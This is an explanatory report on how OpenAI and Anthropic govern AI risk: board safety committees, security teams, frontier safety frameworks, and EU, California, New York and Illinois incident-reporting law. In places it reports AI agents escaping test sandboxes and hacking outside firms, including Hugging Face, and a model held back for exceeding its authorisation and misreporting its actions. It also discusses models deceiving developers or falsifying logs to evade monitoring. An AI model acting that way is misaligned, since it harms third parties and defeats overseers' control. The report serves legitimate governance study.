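# Risk committees and in-house security teams at AI companies

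## What these bodies are and where they sit in a company

Risk committees and in-house security teams are the parts of an AI company that watch for danger in its own work. These companies train large AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The danger may be harm that a model does or helps someone do, or an intrusion into the company's systems, where a thief could copy the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

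A *board committee* is a group of directors who handle a defined part of the board's oversight, such as safety and security. An *executive risk body* is a standing group of managers, whatever the company calls it, that assesses risks and makes or recommends decisions about them. A *security team* protects the company's systems, data and models, and watches for intruders and responds to them. It usually works under a chief information security officer.

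Companies set up such bodies because of a conflict of interest. The firm that builds a model and earns money from it also tests it for danger, sets the safety standard and decides whether the model meets it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that in US aviation the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures, at less than one per billion flight hours. No regulator set such a figure for AI in 2025.

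The pressure to ship comes partly from inside the company. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term AI risk, said when he left in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Observer's *Inside OpenAI's 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024). The pressure also comes from competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues in its introduction that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has therefore dropped its earlier commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors do.

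OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a comparable clause, so the risk bodies at both companies apply rules that allow for competitors' actions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without them, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

### Overseeing, managing and operating

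Directors oversee the company part-time. They can remove the chief executive, demand reports and overturn decisions, but they mostly know only what managers show them. Executives manage the company and decide what to build, how many people work on safeguards and whether to release a model. Safety and security staff do the day-to-day work of running tests, reading logs and cutting off compromised accounts. They tend to learn of trouble first, but they can stop little beyond their own tests unless someone has given them a *decision right*, a recognised authority to take a given decision. Much therefore depends on *escalation*, the passing of a warning to people who can act on it, under set triggers and deadlines.

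At OpenAI, staff test a model and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of safety leaders, reviews the reports and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and accepts whatever risk remains. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 confirms that the SSC is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

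Anthropic gives much of the managing role to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out its safety policy. The board sits above that officer, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust selects a majority of its directors. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company. Two rules address the directors' dependence on managers for information. The board receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go straight to a director. A third rule requires that at least 200 employees receive the company's risk reports without redactions.

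A committee can appear on an organisation chart and still provide little oversight. When OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman led it. The other members were three directors and five of the company's technical and policy heads, so the committee consisted largely of people it was meant to oversee. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, told Observer that she did not expect the other members to have anything close to an equal voice. Altman later left the committee, and The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes a panel of four led by Kolter, a computer science professor who sits on the non-profit's board but not the company's.

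The names given for the two companies come from documents of different dates. Anthropic disclosed its board committee in its 2026 filing to list its shares, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) names its head of security. The Executive Risk Council appears in a list of plans that Anthropic (2026) first posted in October 2024 and keeps on its policy page.

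| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Board body | Safety and Security Committee | Safety and risk committee |
| Executive body or officer | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer; Executive Risk Council (planned, 2024) |
| Head of security | Chief Information Security Officer | Vitaly Gudanets (November 2025) |

### From advice to the power to halt

Bodies with similar names can hold very different powers. Anthropic planned for its Executive Risk Council to oversee the company's security programs. OpenAI announced its Frontier Risk Council in December 2025, and it was to be an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders, according to Coulton's Bloomberg notice *OpenAI* (2025). It helps to ask which of four powers each body has.

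- **Advice.** The body recommends and someone else decides. The SAG works this way. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without it, and the framework spells out that the group cannot "filibuster".
- **Approval.** A decision takes effect only once the body or officer agrees. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models.
- **Veto.** The body can block or overturn a decision that others have taken, as OpenAI's board can.
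- **Power to halt.** The body can stop something already in motion, such as a test, a training run or a release. The SSC can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reported.

These powers differ in practice when the body fails to act because it is late, divided or badly informed. The release waits if it needs the body's approval, and otherwise goes ahead. A veto or a power to halt is therefore only as useful as the information its holder gets in time. Someone whose approval is required can take longer to decide, but also gets the blame for every delay.

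Written powers can also leave gaps. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's share prospectus for decisions such as a risky release to go to the board. A board may also be unable to enforce a decision it has the power to make. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, which is about the strongest action a board can take. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors behind the firing were leaving. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, so the episode is weak evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model. But it shows that employees and investors can undo a decision that the directors were entitled to make.

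### Frontier safety frameworks

Most of these powers come from a *frontier safety framework*, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which safeguards those capabilities trigger and who decides. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi.

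In a typical framework, the company describes a way a model could cause severe harm, sets a capability threshold at which that harm becomes plausible, tests models against the threshold, and commits to certain safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

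METR found that all twelve policies contain something on accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development. At companies without such conditions, a risk body may have to argue for a halt without a written rule to cite.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, so the right to amend them is itself a power. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the SAG recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and the chief executive or a delegate decides, as with a release. Anthropic's current version relies more on disclosure than earlier ones did. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new risk reports let the company signal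 that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. In some cases, a risk body therefore decides what to publish rather than whether to stop.

### The three lines model

The *three lines model* divides risk work among the people who take a risk, those who advise and challenge them, and the internal auditors who check both groups. For example, a criminal could use an AI model that is good at finding software flaws to break into a bank's systems, though the bank could use the same model to repair them.

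The first line is the team that builds the model and wants to release it. One person there is the *risk owner*, answerable for keeping the risk of criminal use within agreed limits. Campos and colleagues give the example of a limit of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so Campos and colleagues translate the limit into two indicators. One tracks the danger, such as the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and the other tracks the protection, such as the share of malicious requests that the safeguards stop. When the danger indicator passes its threshold, the protection indicator has to reach a matching one. Fixing any two of the three values (the limit and the two thresholds) determines the third.

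In 2025, Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had set an explicit limit of this kind. This weakens every later step, because a challenger who thinks a risk is too high has no agreed figure to hold the risk's owner to.

The second line challenges the tests and safeguards. Its members ask whether the testers gave the model the tools and time a determined criminal would have, and whether the safeguards would survive a serious attempt to get round them. At OpenAI, the SAG does this. It can find the safeguards sufficient, find them insufficient and propose other conditions for release, or ask for more evidence. Its independence is limited because the leadership that makes the final decision also appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

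*Internal audit*, the third line, is a unit independent of management that reports to the board. Auditors would review a past release without repeating the hacking tests. They would check whether staff had tested the version that customers received, whether the promised safeguards were running on the day of release, and whether anyone who overruled the second line had recorded the reasons.

An owner and a challenger are likely to disagree when tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert judgment. In such a case, an owner has every reason to ask for one more test, and a challenger has every reason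 to treat the doubt as crossing the Critical threshold. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it has taken the cautious reading in such cases before. Because the Critical level carries a halt to development, that reading can involve a great deal of money.

### Why safety and security now overlap

Safety staff have traditionally dealt with what a model does, and security staff with who gets into the company's systems. The jobs required different training and had different heads. The 2024 version of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee included separate leaders for safety systems, alignment science (the study of how to make models act as people intend), preparedness and security. OpenAI still keeps separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents.

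*Agents*, AI models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a browser or a command line, have blurred the division between safety and security teams. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, another AI company, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. Such an event concerns the safety team because a model exceeded its instructions, and the security team because it is an intrusion, unusually one that came from the company's own test environment. Both teams' response plans can apply, so someone has to decide early which team leads.

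OpenAI warns that a model able to evade its isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It requires safeguards against misbehaviour by models with High-level hacking ability, even for large-scale internal use. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. Security teams have long watched for disloyal insiders, but to watch models they need safety researchers' knowledge of how models behave.

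### What the evidence has to answer

The success of these arrangements depends on whether the bodies change release decisions and whether they make incident response faster or better.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not do well enough at staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. This shows that safety concerns can stop a release, but it counts in favour of a particular committee or advisory group only if the company would otherwise have gone ahead. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the SSC can request delays until the company has put certain safeguards in place, but he cited confidentiality in declining to say whether it had ever halted or altered a release. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such companies govern themselves when the law requires them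 to publish so little.

The most useful evidence on incidents would be a record of how long staff took to notice the first sign, how long the warning took to reach someone with the authority to shut the system down, and how long the people affected waited to be told. Speed alone is not enough, since a team can contain an intrusion within an hour without fixing the vulnerability that allowed it.

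## What the law requires of them

The law increasingly determines what companies must report about incidents and who inside them must manage risk. In December 2026, two statutes applied directly to AI developers. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those rules on August 2, 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

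OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware courts can hold directors personally liable for making no effort to oversee their company's central risks.

| Law | In force | Who is covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties where a model poses "systemic risk" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
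| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models developed or operated in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Large AI developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
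| Delaware duty of oversight | Court-made, since 1996 | Directors and officers of Delaware corporations | Damages, paid to the company |

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. The details are in a Code of Practice. The European Commission (2025) published the Code's safety and security chapter in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies may prove compliance in other ways, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign.

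Under Commitment 8 of the Code, a company has to allocate four responsibilities:

- *Oversight* of the whole risk process goes to a committee of the board or to another suitable independent body.
- *Ownership* goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They also manage the response to serious incidents, and they assign parts of the job to managers below them.
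- *Support and monitoring* goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- *Assurance*, which means checking on the board's behalf that the process is adequate, goes to someone like a head of internal audit, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. A company that follows the whole scheme is presumed to have met this part of the Code. A company organized differently can still comply, but it has to show that its arrangement meets the requirements. The ban on combining jobs is the most demanding element, because the people who built a new model often understand it best, but they cannot also be the executive who monitors its risks.

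The Code also makes the board responsible for seeing that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power, but it sets no amounts. Computing power matters because thorough testing of a large model uses the same chips that research and product teams want. The Code's provisions on risk culture are even looser and mostly give examples of good signs: anonymous surveys show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, managers act on internal reports, and nobody suffers retaliation for informing the authorities.

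The reporting rules in Commitment 9 are much more exact. The clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the time allowed depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
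| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The first report must cover the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report analyzing the root cause is due within 60 days of resolution.

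The Code's list of harms is wider than the Act's. The Act's definition of a serious incident (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025) covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it has no legal duty to report a break-in that did little damage. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

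### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to publish a frontier safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, but it does not require any particular committee or officer. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its own processes, and how the company reviews risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, including by insiders, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

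A framework that names one responsible officer could satisfy these provisions as well as one that sets up four committees. But a company must follow the framework it publishes. It must also review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework or a misleading statement about compliance. Only large developers face this penalty, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

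In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to comply with its own framework. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that OpenAI had released a model that crossed its "High" threshold for hacking without the safeguards against misbehaviour that the framework prescribed for such a model. OpenAI disputed this. The case illustrates an incentive for companies to write vague frameworks, because a breach is easier to show when the framework is precise.

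SB 53's reporting deadlines look similar to Europe's. A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of a critical safety incident, however, is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

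- someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means a single incident in which the model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

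If a thief copies a company's most dangerous model and nobody is hurt, a signatory of the EU Code has five days to report it, but California's 15-day duty would probably not apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise the deception clause because officials often need the information in a report to know whether a model meant to deceive, or whether its conduct shows greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure.

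The law's rules on staff warnings are more useful to a board. A large developer must give employees who assess or manage these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. It must update whoever made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board on possible breaches of its safety policy resemble this quarterly reporting, which California law now requires of every large developer.

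The same employees may also report to the attorney general or a federal authority. If the company retaliates, the employee only has to show that the warning contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Engineers outside the safety and security teams do not have these protections, though California's general whistleblower law still covers them. In Europe, the AI Office runs an anonymous inbox for anyone with a professional connection to a model provider (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

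### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The two deadlines also start at different points. Under the December 2025 agreement between the governor and lawmakers, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the 72 hours start when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly also reports later. When the governor signed the bill, her office put the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

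New York's law omits whistleblower protections and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The requirements could therefore become more specific without a new law.

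*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party. The requirement starts in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

The penalties in these AI laws fall on companies, but Delaware's duty of oversight can make directors personally liable. The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over improper payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them important information.

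The Delaware Supreme Court set out the test for directors' oversight liability in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they had such a system and consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings. In either case, plaintiffs must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

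For more than two decades plaintiffs rarely got past the first hearing, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company. Three people had died after Blue Bell sold ice cream contaminated with listeria. The company made little else, so food safety was critical to its survival. Yet its board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the minutes contained no sign that directors had heard of them. Blue Bell answered that it followed food safety regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court held that this was not enough, because the directors themselves had to make an effort to monitor the central risk.

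Two years later, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing's audit committee dealt with risk in general, but no committee was responsible for monitoring aircraft safety. The board did not discuss safety regularly and had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. According to the complaint, the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board lacked a system for monitoring safety and that it ignored a warning.

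Both cases then settled without a judgment against the directors, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Liability remains rare for several reasons. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so they must first show why the board cannot decide whether to sue. They must also allege specific facts about what directors knew before they can question anyone under oath. Even a poor oversight system is usually a sufficient defence, because a board that made some real attempt has seldom acted in bad faith. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders had used the company's software to reach its customers. The full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for about two years, but it had assigned the subject to committees, and the plaintiffs could not point to a law that the directors had knowingly let the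 company break.

SB 53 may make such cases easier to bring against AI companies. A company that violates its published safety framework now also violates the law, and the quarterly staff reports create a record of what directors were told. A director who received three reports about the same disabled safeguard and did nothing would have a much weaker defense than the SolarWinds board had. Officers could also be liable, since the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that they owe a duty of oversight within their own area. That duty would plausibly apply to a chief information security officer.

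The duty applies less directly to OpenAI, because its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of a non-profit, which has no shareholders to sue on its behalf. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the non-profit instead, and each has an agreement with OpenAI that covers safety oversight.

### A break-in that the company notices on day 8

Suppose New York's law has taken effect and a large developer is testing an unreleased model. The developer has signed the EU Code and does business in California and New York. On day 0 the model escapes its test environment, breaks into an outside company and copies confidential records. Nobody is hurt. On day 8 a security engineer finds the traffic in the logs and traces it to the model.

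| Rule | Clock starts | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | Day 8, when the company learns of its model's involvement | Day 13 | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code, update if unresolved | Day 13, with the first report | Day 41 | The same authorities |
| SB 53, if this is a critical safety incident | Day 8, on discovery | Day 23 | California Office of Emergency Services |
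| SB 53, if the incident also threatens life | When the company discovers the danger | 24 hours later | Police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act, if this is a critical safety incident | When the company determines that it is one, say day 12 | Day 15 | New York State |

Only the European deadlines are likely to apply. With no injuries and modest damage, the company might have to report in California only under the deception clause, if the model had falsified its logs to hide from monitoring and the episode also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena note, so its 72-hour deadline would often not apply either. California's emergency office took a narrow view of the Hugging Face break-in, telling lawmakers in August 2026 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

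Even the European duty is open to dispute. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, but that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Whether it covers an unreleased model is an obvious point of contention, since it mainly regulates models on the EU market. In practice, both companies briefed the Commission before disclosing the hacks publicly, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express).

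None of these reporting rules requires the developer to notify the company its model broke into. Data breach laws generally place the duty to warn customers on the organisation that holds their data, so that company has to discover the intrusion or hear about it from the developer before it can warn anyone. The developer's own directors might also learn of the break-in late. If the engineer files an anonymous warning on day 9, SB 53 entitles the engineer to an update within a month, but the directors need not see the warning until the quarterly report.

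The eight days before discovery don't count toward any of the deadlines. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet all of them, but it may still have broken the law if its published framework promised better monitoring.

### Who checks whether the arrangements work

Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports much of this objection. Large developers must send the state summaries of how they assessed the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but SB 53 doesn't provide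 for inspections or audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on older law. The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance and seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI itself has called for SB 53 to require monitoring for conduct that could breach a third party's security while models are being trained and tested, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

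In late August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An evaluation would test the model and its safeguards, but to learn whether a risk committee has any influence, officials would have to read the record of key decisions that signatories of the Code must keep and produce on request.

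The Illinois audits will add a regular outside check from 2028. But they test whether a company follows its framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

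## Setting up a committee at board level

A company can assign safety oversight to an ordinary committee of its board. OpenAI has gone further and placed the committee in a nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic has a board committee and an outside trust that chooses most of the directors.

Whoever sets up such a committee has to decide who sits on it, who appoints and removes the members, what it may stop, what managers must tell it and what staff it gets. OpenAI has changed the SSC three times since forming it, so the committee's history shows what each choice involves.

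| Date | Members | Power over releases | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four directors, including Altman, and five company experts | Recommendations to the full board | OpenAI's board |
| September 2024 | Four directors, none of them OpenAI staff | Delay, together with the full board | OpenAI's board |
| October 2025 | Chair may not sit on the company's board | Halt, even if the model meets OpenAI's thresholds | Board of the nonprofit |
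| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | No announced change | Board of the nonprofit |

### Who sits on it

The first version of OpenAI's committee had plenty of technical knowledge but little independence. Bret Taylor chaired it (OpenAI, 2024), and the company experts on it included the chief scientist and the head of security. They knew the models far better than an outside director could, but they would have been reviewing their own departments' work.

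The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards. The company then changed the committee's membership, as it announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman, Taylor and the five experts were no longer members, and Kolter became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general.

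That left one machine learning specialist among the four members, Kolter, whom OpenAI had recruited as a director for that expertise. The other three could judge a security plan or a manager's candour, but they would often have needed help from Kolter or the company to interpret a test result.

Christiano's appointment in September 2026 added a second specialist. Christiano once worked at OpenAI, advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI in line with human interests. In 2023 Christiano was a member of Anthropic's trust, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Few people outside the companies that build these models understand them well, so it isn't surprising that two rivals turned to the same person.

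Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, according to KSL: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither comes from AI research, so both have to rely on others for technical advice, though Narasimhan does know an industry that has to test its products before selling them. A committee of two can meet at short notice, but it has no majority if its members disagree.

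A director can also lack independence without being an employee. OpenAI's agreement with California requires a majority of the company's directors to have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides who qualifies. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, pointed out that each runs a business that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. A customer may well want the next model released soon, though not necessarily if it is unsafe.

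### Who appoints and removes the members

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed the company to change the plan. Delaware's attorney general could intervene because state law makes that official the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

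In October 2025 OpenAI instead turned the business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the nonprofit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out these powers but has no rule on who chooses the Foundation's own directors.

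The weak point is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Every other member of the SSC therefore helped govern the company that the committee oversees.

The memorandum addresses this conflict by requiring directors, on safety and security matters, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each.

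This duty is unusually strict, but it is hard to enforce because nobody can see a director's reasons. A director may also sincerely believe that OpenAI has to stay ahead of its rivals to fulfil its mission, and will then usually see the same decision as best for both the mission and profits. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that, with so many directors on both boards, it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Even a director who serves only the Foundation has a reason to care about profits, because the charity's wealth depends on its 26% stake in the company, worth close to $200 billion.

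Both attorneys general also required a second director, serving only the nonprofit, to be appointed within a year of the restructuring. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had yet to name one. The company announced Christiano's appointment on September 9. The complaint may have sped this up, but OpenAI had to appoint someone by late October anyway. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would join both boards, which would not have met the requirement. However, the OpenAI Foundation describes the role on the company's board as that of a non-voting observer.

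Delaware requires two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. California's wording differs slightly, calling for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair (NFP means the nonprofit). Read strictly, that means someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 and would have to give up a seat on the company's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that grades the company's compliance, accepts that Christiano meets the requirement, but it calls this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards.

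Anthropic tries to separate the people who choose directors from the people who profit. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which trustees manage for a stated purpose and not for the benefit of particular people. It is meant to have five trustees, who hold a special class of stock, Class T, that carries no right to the company's profits but lets them elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how this power was to grow as time passed and the company raised money. The trust started with one board seat of five and now controls four of seven. Its appointees became a majority when Narasimhan joined the board, according to Anthropic.

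The seven co-founders control the other three seats. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. The remaining 49.9% belongs to the holders of ordinary Class A shares, who include the founders and the investors who bought in when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Those investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, even together.

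The trust's independence also depends partly on the founders, who helped select the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that giving five people so much responsibility was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Before the flotation, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms and that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it.

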